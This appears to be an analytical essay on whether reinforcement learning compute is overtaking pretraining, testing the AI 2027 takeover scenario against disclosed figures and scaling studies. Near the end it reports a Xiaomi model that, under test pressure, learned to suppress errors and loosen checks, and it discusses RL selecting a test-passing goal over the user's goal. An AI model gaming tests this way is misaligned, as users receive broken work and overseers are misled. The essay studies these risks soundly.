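The evidence for closed models is only indirect. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved only through post-training and more RL. They don't explain how they know this. If they are right, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rose with every release of OpenAI's main models, since RL grew while pretraining stayed the same. But this doesn't establish whether RL compute ever matched pretraining compute, because a very small amount of RL can grow several times over and still be far smaller.

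OpenAI did not stop pretraining in that period either. Denain and Wu list GPT-4.5 among the released models from OpenAI's final training runs for 2024. A count that follows only the line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would leave it out.

Kourabi and Patel also report that by January 2026 OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining and could again use it to improve its models. They add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had never stopped getting large gains from bigger pretraining runs. Xiaomi's runs also point to continued investment in pretraining. Flash was pretrained on more than three times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, and Pro's pretraining took more than twice as many operations. This evidence doesn't fit a steady move away from pretraining, although RL could still be growing faster.

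Kourabi and Patel think Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% of the model's pretraining compute at launch. Google increased post-training compute for Gemini 3, but they believe it remained small compared with other labs. They put post-training for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, at around 5% of pretraining compute in January 2026. Neither company has confirmed the analysts' claims.

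OpenAI made public statements in August and September 2026 about its largest planned RL run. "Largest" is relative to the company's other RL runs, so it doesn't indicate how the run compares with pretraining. None of the sources discussed here gives RL's share of compute for a closed model released in 2026.

### The figures together

| Model | Date | RL or post-training | Pretraining | Ratio | Source | Status |
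|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 5,000 chip-hours | 2.664 million chip-hours | 0.2% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 20% | Epoch AI | Estimated |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 147,000 chip-hours | 2.664 million chip-hours | 5.5% | DeepSeek | Hours disclosed |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 10 times o1's RL | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's chart, as read by Epoch AI | Inferred |
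| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | About 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Under 1% | Epoch AI | Estimated |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Not given | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI | Estimated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Not given | Not given | Likely under 5% | Kourabi and Patel | Analysts' claim |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 100% | xAI | Company claim |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Not given | Not given | Over 10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Disclosed |
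| Qwen | Jan 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 5% | Kourabi and Patel | Analysts' claim |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | Not given | Not given | Over 100% | Cursor | Company claim |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sep 2026 | $2.6 million | About $12 million | 21% in dollars, 0.4% in FLOP | *MiMo-V2.6* | RL cost disclosed, the rest inferred |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Sep 2026 | $0.9 million | About $7 million | 13% in dollars, 0.3% in FLOP | *MiMo-V2.6* | RL cost disclosed, the rest inferred |

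The rows don't form a single trend line because some cover only RL and others cover all post-training, and they mix chip-hours, dollars and operations. The companies also publish for different reasons, and have an incentive to leave things out if they want to look efficient or to count generously if they want to look ahead in RL.

The safest comparison is between models from one company. DeepSeek's RL compute rose from 5.5% of pretraining compute for R1 to more than 10% for V3.2, assuming it measured both against the same pretraining run. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. DeepSeek's figures are below that projection, though xAI's claim fits it.

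### From short problems to long tasks

The early reasoning models had very little RL on the long agentic tasks that matter most in takeover scenarios. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they did not apply large-scale RL extensively to software engineering because checking each attempt took so long that it slowed the whole process. Where they had no reliable way to score answers, they limited RL to hundreds of steps.

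The fine-tuning data for R1 suggests that the tasks were short. The roughly 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, and nearly all consisted of one question and one answer. About 600,000 of them were reasoning problems whose solutions came from a model partway through RL.

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had built a large stock of agentic tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 of them:

| Type of task | Number | Share of the agentic tasks |
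|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 59% |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | 29% |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% |
| General tasks, such as planning | 4,417 | 5% |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek took reported bugs and their fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub and had the model try to fix each bug. Automated tests then checked whether the bug was gone and everything else still worked. One of the general tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou, with no repeated restaurants and with spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. A person could probably plan this trip in an hour or two.

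These counts don't measure how much RL compute went to agentic tasks. DeepSeek trained the model on these tasks in the same stage as maths, other reasoning problems and human preferences, and a hard software repair can use many times more tokens than a simple search. The model could handle at most 128,000 tokens of context, which ruled out very long projects unless it dropped or summarized earlier material.

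MiMo-V2.6's episodes averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, with a maximum context of a million. That average is 20 to 28 times the average length of R1's fine-tuning examples, though some of the text probably came from tools rather than the model. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4%, and following long contexts 3%. The coding figure includes competition problems, which are usually much shorter than software projects, and Xiaomi's report does not give separate figures for the two. Still, the average is so high that most of the tokens must have come from long episodes.

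Spending on training environments suggests that the closed labs moved in the same direction. An environment is the simulated website or software in which a model attempts its tasks. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, with coding the most in demand. Website copies often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent, which at that price would come to several million dollars. Labs can reuse an environment for many models, so this spending is a poor measure of the compute used for training.

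The scenarios' premise that training tasks would get longer has held up better than their premise about compute shares. In less than two years, published training recipes went from single maths questions to software tasks with many steps. They have not reached the week-long tasks that Agent-3 occasionally trains on in *AI 2027*, let alone Agent-4's training, which consists mostly of long tasks.

### Comparison with AI 2027

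In Dean's schedule, post-training takes up 40% of training compute in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2026, or about 67%, 100% and 150% of the compute used for the rest of training.

The 2024 figure looks much too high. Dean supposed that OpenAI ran RL on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months, which is about 180 million chip-hours, or $365 million at $2 an hour. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were still working toward spending of that size. Amodei was discussing the new kind of RL for reasoning, and Dean's post-training column covers more, but other post-training is unlikely to make up the difference. DeepSeek's post-training of V3, for example, cost only $10,000.

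The schedule may also overstate the total compute used for training runs in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. Dean's example, with pretraining included, would cost about $950 million at $2 an hour. Part of the gap could come from training runs for models that OpenAI never released, which the $500 million estimate excludes.

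For 2025, Grok 4 fits the schedule almost exactly if xAI's claim is accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far below the schedule, and so is DeepSeek-V3.2 if all the pretraining behind it is counted. But Dean's shares cover only one period's spending, which can change how a model compares with the schedule.

To turn its previous model into V3.2, DeepSeek did extra pretraining on about 946 billion tokens, roughly 6% of the number in V3's original run. The post-training budget was more than 10% of that run's cost. If DeepSeek spent the whole budget on V3.2, post-training made up around 60% of the model's new compute, which is above Dean's figure for 2025. This estimate is rough because it leaves out any other pretraining DeepSeek did that year and assumes each token took as much compute as in the original run. The same accounting would support Dean even more strongly at OpenAI if Kourabi and Patel are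 right that OpenAI's main models shared one old base.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Composer 1.5 is above parity, as the schedule requires, but it is a specialized model built on an existing base. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has a ratio of about 21% in dollars, well short of 150%, and Qwen was at about 5% in January. These low ratios may not count against the schedule, because Dean was describing the leading American company and Chinese developers are behind. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that open models have received too little investment in post-training, and Kourabi and Patel describe most Chinese labs as still early in scaling up RL. Google is harder to reconcile with the schedule, because it is a leading company with plenty of compute and, according to Kourabi and Patel, has one of the lowest ratios.

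It is unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that most resemble the fictional OpenBrain, will match the schedule in 2026. The schedule's biggest claim, the jump to 90% in early 2027, also can't be checked yet, and it depends on OpenBrain no longer pretraining new large models. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI entered 2026 having just regained the ability to improve its models through pretraining, which would give it less reason to stop.

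## Whether reinforcement learning can keep outgrowing pretraining

RL compute grew quickly between 2024 and 2026 partly because it started small. A company could multiply it by ten without adding much to its total training bill. Once RL takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase requires either a much bigger budget or far less pretraining, so the early growth rate is a poor guide to later growth.

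### Growth before and after parity

Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that RL compute could keep growing as fast as it had from o1 to o3 only until it caught up with the total compute of the largest training runs, which was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected RL compute to grow at that slower rate from then on. It thought progress in reasoning models might slow too, unless most of it had come from better data and algorithms.

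Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining grows fourfold a year. In one year RL grows 1,000-fold, so the ratio of RL to pretraining rises 250-fold. The time it takes to rise from 1% to 100% is:

time to parity = log(100) / log(250) ≈ 0.83 years, or ten months

The starting point makes little difference. If RL starts at 0.1%, parity takes 15 months. The growth rate matters much more. If RL compute grows tenfold a year instead of tenfold every four months, parity takes five years.

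After parity, raising RL's share of compute can no longer multiply RL compute by much. On a fixed budget, going from a 1% share to a 50% share multiplies RL compute by 50. Going from 50% to 95% multiplies it by only 1.9 and cuts pretraining to a tenth. If pretraining had been growing fourfold a year, that cut would return it to its level of about 20 months earlier. A company could avoid the cut by holding pretraining constant and giving all its new compute to RL. But its total budget would have to grow tenfold before RL reached 95%, which would also take about 20 months if the budget grew fourfold a year.

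Even if RL compute keeps growing at its early rate, it can therefore come to dominate training only if developers also decide that more pretraining isn't worth the cost, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

The total compute budget may not keep growing fourfold a year either. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the compute of a leading training system was growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. At that pace, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks companies can't afford the second figure unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending levels off, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years. One reader of the post expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year, partly because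 chip production would keep expanding. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take five years.

Nesov also suggests that developers might move compute away from pretraining because they could run out of text. Mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter than ordinary models to make the best use of their compute. For a model that uses about one in 32 of its experts at a time, he suggests 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a pretraining run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he thought 2026 hardware would allow, would need 400 trillion tokens.

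The largest datasets disclosed at the time contained 36 to 40 trillion tokens. An experiment Nesov cites found that repeating text up to about five times works nearly as well as using new text, which stretches these datasets to 200 trillion. A training run in 2028 on a $140 billion system would need 1,400 trillion. Developers could train on video instead, or accept a less efficient run. But if RL can make good use of the compute, a shortage of text would be a strong reason to use it for RL.

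### What more RL compute buys

When Nesov wrote his post in spring 2025, he saw no public evidence that RL on checkable problems kept paying off beyond a modest amount of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published the first large study of this question that October, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained mostly on maths problems and tested the model on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

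R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and R is the score after an amount of RL compute C. The ceiling A is the score the model would approach with unlimited RL. The midpoint C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues estimated B at about 2 for ScaleRL, the training recipe they recommend. With that exponent, a model has made 10% of its possible gain at a third of the midpoint, 90% at three times the midpoint and 99% at ten times, after which more compute can add only the last 1%.

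The curve predicted long runs well. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half closely followed the prediction. This is good evidence that RL can remain stable and useful for thousands of steps, but the run was small. At the utilization that Denain and Wu assume for RL, it used at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.2% of a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

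The equation holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Developers can raise the ceiling by changing the training recipe, although Khatri and colleagues found that most choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. In one experiment, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches also raised it. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling, which suggests that RL on longer tasks can absorb more compute before it levels off.

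Khatri and colleagues also applied their recipe to a larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and it beat the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This gives a company that wants more from RL a reason to keep pretraining bigger models rather than spend nearly its whole budget on RL.

### Ord's estimate

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) compared RL compute with inference compute, which a trained model uses to produce its answers. Reasoning models can use more inference compute by writing longer chains of thought. Ord concluded that RL compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

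Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Each shows the model's score on the AIME maths competition as one kind of compute rises about 100-fold. With more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second line as half as steep, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases (10,000-fold) instead of two (100-fold). OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. The RL scores in these charts imply that a rise from 20% to 80% would take roughly a 4,000-fold to 7,000-fold increase, so 10,000 is a rounded figure.

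Ord also compares successive models. Since o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, his estimate implies that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to reach the same score. OpenAI's charts show roughly that. They also show that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on tests of software repair and advanced science. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 received, so this comparison supports the estimate only if GPT-5 had ten times as much as o3.

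OpenAI may also have built o1 and o3 on different base models. Nesov thinks it very likely did, while Kourabi and Patel say that both models came from GPT-4o. If Nesov is right, some of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from better pretraining, and RL's return was even lower than Ord estimated.

Ord compares RL with pretraining by way of inference. He uses two earlier estimates, one of them based on board games, that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By his rule, a 1,000-fold increase in inference is worth a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL. An improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI increased pretraining compute about 100-fold, would therefore take a million times as much RL. This conclusion is much less certain than the comparison with inference, because it combines results from different settings and extrapolates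 a trend that OpenAI's charts show over a 10,000-fold range at most.

The consequences for cost depend less on these conversions. If RL rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute increases by only 9%. A tenfold increase in RL from parity with pretraining makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025, Ord expected that companies might get one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL compute before cheap RL growth ended. In a revised version the next month, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or 100-fold increase.

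Under Ord's forecast, RL could still dominate training compute. If RL and pretraining started with equal compute, a tenfold increase in RL with pretraining held constant would give RL 91% of the total, close to what *AI 2027* assumes for early 2027. But the company would spend much more for a modest improvement.

Some readers of Ord's essay objected that inference can't replace RL, because a model's scores eventually level off as it thinks for longer and RL can raise that level. One reader asked whether Grok 4 before RL could match the finished model if given 100 times as much inference compute. Ord writes that RL let an early reasoning model productively use chains of thought about 30 times longer, and that this accounted for most of its improvement. Developers who want longer chains to keep improving scores may therefore need more RL, even if each increase in RL helps only a little at a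 fixed chain length.

Ord connects RL's poor scaling to how little information it gets from each FLOP. Another objection is that a constant inefficiency would not change the slope. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, every gain would need 10,000 times as much compute, but the line on a logarithmic chart would be just as steep. The line would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on, which longer answers could cause. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope if the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

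In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, answers grew roughly this way, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 steps. Developers can limit the length of answers, and they will have more reason to buy better training tasks as compute becomes a larger expense. The slope in the o1 chart may therefore partly reflect an early training recipe.

### How to divide a budget

The compute claim depends mainly on how RL's return compares with pretraining's. If each tenfold increase in a stage's compute improves the model by a fixed amount (that stage's return), the best split gives each stage a share of compute proportional to its return. At that split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other makes no difference. By Ord's conversion, pretraining's return is three times RL's, so RL should get a quarter of the operations at any budget. One of his critics guessed that pretraining's return is only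 1.5 to 2 times RL's, which would put RL's share between 33% and 40%. RL's return would have to be nineteen times pretraining's to justify a 95% share.

This calculation treats the two stages as independent, but better pretraining can also make RL work better. Shen and colleagues measured this in their chess experiments, published in July 2026. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human games. They then took models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, stopped pretraining at different points, and gave each resulting model the same fine-tuning followed by RL on puzzles. This gave them 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, to which they fitted a formula:

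score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts human moves. The first term, f(L), is the score after a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ FLOP. The second term adjusts the score when the RL compute, C_RL, differs from C_ref. Each tenfold increase in C_RL adds g points, and g depends on the number of parameters, N, and pretraining tokens, T.

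Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models with more pretraining tokens gained more from each increase in RL. The number of tokens affected this gain more than the number of parameters did. This makes freezing pretraining less attractive, because the return on RL depends on how much pretraining came before it.

Shen and colleagues then worked out the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget was small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, since RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller improvements and the best share for RL rose. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's best share rose from 5% to 32% across the runs. According to the fitted formula, when developers can also choose the size of the model, that share rises from about 20% at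 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

These shares are measured in operations. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main utilization ranges, 28% of operations would take about 47% of chip time. A company could therefore follow the best split in this experiment and still use nearly as much chip time for RL as for pretraining. RL's share would be below Dean's 60% of chip time for 2026, and far below 95%.

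A developer could move some way from the best split without lowering the predicted score much. The results also depend on how success is measured. The figures above are for solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When Shen and colleagues gave models 16 attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, RL helped the larger models very little, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute.

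The rising trend is more likely than the percentages to carry over to large language models. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model and maths problems. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and larger gains from each increase in RL. They didn't calculate the best split for maths, and they warn against using the chess figures to predict results for language models. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, a program can check every move exactly, and the loss fell much faster with extra data than it does for language.

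The formula was also less accurate at the edge of its range. When the researchers predicted the results of the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models alone, the typical error was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, around three times the error for the other sizes. The study's largest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, and frontier runs are at least 100,000 times as large. The best share could pass 50% if it kept rising up to that scale, but the experiments can't show whether it would.

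Neither calculation accounts for skills that pretraining can barely teach. Human writing contains few complete records of someone using a computer for days, with every command and mistake. If customers pay mainly for that kind of work, a developer might use most of its compute for RL even though pretraining does more for general ability. This is probably the best argument for an RL share well above 28%, and it depends on developers having enough suitable tasks.

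### The supply of tasks

Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a shortage of tasks could stop RL from growing. The tasks have to be hard enough to teach the model something, varied enough that it doesn't just learn a few tricks, and possible to score. It may be difficult to find, write or generate enough of them, and nobody knew how well training on maths and code would carry over to subjects with less definite answers.

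More attempts at the same problems can only partly replace new problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 chip-hours to find how best to allocate a given amount of RL compute on a fixed set of problems. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget, then levelled off. They tried as many as 2,048 attempts per problem, but 512 remained better. On harder problems, the best number levelled off sooner. Cheng and colleagues compare this to pretraining, where making a model larger eventually stops helping unless the developer also adds data.

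A rough calculation shows how many tasks parity would take. By the simple formula, a model pretrained on ten trillion tokens reaches parity after generating 7.5 trillion tokens in RL. If episodes average 130,000 tokens, about the same as for MiMo-V2.6, that is 58 million episodes. If the model makes 16 attempts each time it is given a task, the developer has to present tasks 3.6 million times. Khatri and colleagues reused their maths problems, and at their usual batch size, a run as long as their largest would go through the whole set about seven times. A developer who reused tasks at that rate would need roughly 500,000 of them, about six times the number of agentic tasks DeepSeek listed for V3.2.

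That seems achievable for a large company, especially since longer episodes reduce the number needed. For an RL share of 95%, the same calculation gives about ten million tasks. Developers can generate many of these automatically, as DeepSeek did with bug reports, but the tasks must also stay difficult as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. A stronger model uses up the supply faster under such a rule.

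Scoring also has to be more reliable for hard tasks than for easy ones. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. If the model succeeds half the time, about 2% of rewarded attempts are failures. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about two thirds are, so RL mostly reinforces failed attempts that the checker accepted. Better checkers can reduce the error rate but use more compute.

Training on long tasks takes time as well as compute. The largest ScaleRL run had 7,400 steps. If every episode took four hours and each step waited for the last one to finish, that many steps would take more than three years. Developers can avoid much of this delay by generating new episodes while the model trains on earlier ones. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when training could run up to eight steps ahead of generation. With the same limit, 7,400 steps would still take about five months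 with four-hour episodes and almost 18 years with week-long ones.

A developer can get around this by using fewer, much larger steps, as Xiaomi did with about 25,000 episodes in each, without reducing total compute. But many more episodes then run at once, and attempts at the same problem become less useful as their number grows, so larger steps increase the need for different tasks. Developers can also train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over to longer ones, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3.

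RL could still scale on long tasks, but the evidence that it scales predictably comes almost entirely from short ones. Khatri et al. studied maths and some code, and left agentic tasks to future work. Cheng et al. and Shen et al. also used problems whose answers a program can check. Nesov's doubt about whether RL generalizes far beyond competition maths and coding is therefore harder to dismiss than his doubt about longer training.

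Nesov was also concerned that RL may mostly be elicitation. He cited a study in which RL-trained models beat their base models when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and developers have to return to pretraining to raise that limit.

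### RL during pretraining

The comparison so far has assumed that a developer finishes pretraining before starting RL, but researchers have begun to test other arrangements. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with RL, fine-tuned others on worked solutions, and fine-tuned a third group before applying RL.

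On grade-school maths, RL helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did better than fine-tuning alone and about as well as both together. On competition maths, RL alone improved scores by 5% to 10% but never matched fine-tuning.

The early results were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL helped in some runs and did nothing in others that differed only in their random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the best of four. The good and bad runs had nearly identical scores on the training problems, so a developer couldn't have told them apart by those scores alone. The experiments show that a model can start learning from RL long before pretraining ends, at least on easy problems. But the researchers applied RL to separate copies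 and didn't return them to pretraining, so the experiments don't show whether alternating between the two would work better than the usual order.

Other researchers use pretraining text for RL. For example, the model can write out reasoning before it predicts the next part of a document and earn a reward when the prediction is right. Bansal and colleagues list several methods that apply RL to pretraining data, and note that they often start from a model that has already had ordinary pretraining. A developer could use these methods to create an almost unlimited number of RL tasks without building environments or writing tests, because the original text supplies the answers.

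This method could make RL compute grow very quickly. If a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning for each token it predicts, applying the method to just 1% of a ten-trillion-token dataset generates ten trillion tokens, enough for RL compute to pass pretraining compute by the simple formula. The compute claim would then be true as usually counted. But the model would be rewarded for predicting human writing, not for completing long agentic tasks, so this growth would do little to support the idea that its goals will stop coming from human text.

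## Whether a larger share of compute means a larger influence on the model

Someone who says that RL dominates a model's training could mean that RL used more compute than pretraining, that it supplied more information, that it changed the weights more, or that it changed the model's behavior more. The influence claim is about behavior, and it treats compute as a guide to it. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built directly on the V3 base model, shows how badly the four measures can disagree:

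| Measure | RL for R1-Zero | Pretraining of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Under 147,000 chip-hours | 2.664 million chip-hours |
| Information in the feedback | Up to about 5.3 million bits | Roughly 44 trillion bits |
| Weights changed | 14% | All of them |
| Behavior | Average answer grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens | The model became able to write text at all |

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of ways to fine-tune models with fewer resources, counts one bit for each of the 5.3 million episodes in R1-Zero's training. The pretraining figure is based on an assumed 3 bits or so for each of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights before and after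 RL.

RL supplied about one eight-millionth as much information as pretraining, which would be hard to guess from answers that became eighteen times longer.

### Information per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord argues that RL gives a model very little to learn from per unit of compute. In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then gets the correct one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. If the model already knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Later in training, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, and Ord estimates that only about 3 bits are left.

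An RL episode with a pass-or-fail score gives the model one result at the very end. The average information in that result depends on p, the model's chance of passing:

information per episode = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A model gets the most information per episode, 1 bit, when it passes half the time. At a 10% pass rate it gets 0.47 bits, and at 1% it gets 0.08. Ord assumes that reasoning models of o1's generation use more than 10,000 tokens per episode, so they get less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per episode, which would make the information per FLOP about a millionth of what pretraining provides.

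In the earlier example of a model pretrained on ten trillion tokens, RL reached the same compute after 7.5 million episodes of a million tokens each. Those episodes provide at most 7.5 million bits of information, while the pretraining text contains about 30 trillion, or four million times as much. With 20,000-token episodes, RL needs 375 million episodes to match the pretraining compute, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 80,000. Longer tasks therefore let RL match pretraining compute in fewer episodes, but they also reduce the information the model receives. This is a difficulty for scenarios in which RL on long tasks takes over from pretraining, since they rely on the kind of RL that provides the least feedback per FLOP.

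Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and that models may learn much less in either kind of training. He adds that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining cover details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes a similar point about supervised fine-tuning. A worked example contains many details, and nothing in it marks which ones made the solution correct, so the model has to learn them all. RL's signal is much smaller but cleaner, because features that correlate with high scores recur across attempts and add up, while irrelevant ones tend to cancel out.

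### Choosing among goals the model can already represent

Suppose a base model can represent a million different goals, each equally likely to end up guiding its behavior. Singling one out takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which twenty error-free yes-or-no answers could provide. The 7.5 million episodes in the parity example could provide 375,000 times as much information. Ord's argument therefore can't rule out that RL has a large influence on the model's goals, even if it adds almost nothing to what the model knows.

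Extra compute influences a model's goal only if the scores depend on that goal. Consider one model whose goal is to do what the user asked and another whose goal is to pass the tests. On a task where the tests check exactly what the user wanted, both models get the same score, so the episode favors neither goal. If the scores differ in one episode in 10,000, they differ in 750 of 7.5 million episodes, which is probably enough to favor one goal even if some of those scores are wrong. If they never differ, extra compute won't help. The influence therefore depends on the number of episodes in which the goals lead to different scores, and a developer can raise that number by choosing different tasks without adding any compute.

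The million goals also won't start out equally likely. Singling out a goal that starts with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a goal that pretraining made very unlikely needs more evidence. RL might provide more than enough bits. But when a likely goal and an unlikely one earn the same reward, the reward doesn't push the model from one to the other, so the pretraining prior determines which goal it ends up with.

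*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by Anthropic researchers, describes a view in which a base model implicitly holds many hypotheses about what sort of author wrote a piece of text. On this view, when fine-tuning rewards or demonstrates a response, it strengthens the hypotheses that predicted that response and weakens the others, much as a person might update on evidence. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong for the data. But if it is even roughly right, counting bits greatly understates how much RL can change a model's character.

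Developers have also begun to get more than one bit of information out of each episode. In the RL run described in *MiMo-V2.6*, an AI agent wrote criteria for coding tasks with high pass rates by comparing earlier attempts. A grader scored each new attempt on the quality of the solution and on how the model had worked, for example whether it checked the effects of its changes. The reward was the product of the two scores and the test result, so a failed attempt still got zero. For the other coding tasks, a grader ranked the passing attempts in each group and shifted credit toward the better ones.

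If 8 of 16 attempts pass, the test results carry at most 16 bits for the whole group. Fully ranking the eight that pass adds log₂(8!), or about 15 bits, which nearly doubles the total. The written criteria help most when all 16 attempts pass, because the test results are then identical. These extra bits are far too few to close Ord's gap. Even a reward with 32 usable bits per episode, far more than Ord expects a model to be able to use, would leave text ahead by a factor of 125,000 in the parity example.

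What the extra information is about can matter more than how much of it there is. Xiaomi compared coding runs of its smaller model with and without the ranking. Under pressure to pass more tests, the model trained without it increasingly used workarounds, such as suppressing errors and loosening checks. The model trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. Grading was a small part of Xiaomi's RL cost, but better scores changed the model's behavior. More training on the old scores would probably have made the workarounds worse.

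### Changes to the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much of a network RL changes by comparing published models from before and after RL. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

The highest values in the RL range come from methods that learn from a fixed set of rated answers. Four of the models learned from their own attempts instead, and their unchanged share was between 68.5% and 86%. R1-Zero was at the upper end, even though its run was much longer than most academic runs.

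The weights that did not change were unnecessary for the training. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs from the start and allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. In the run that used the model's own attempts, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a maths test, compared with 69.8% for the original, and over 90% of its weights ended at the same values as the original's. When they varied the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

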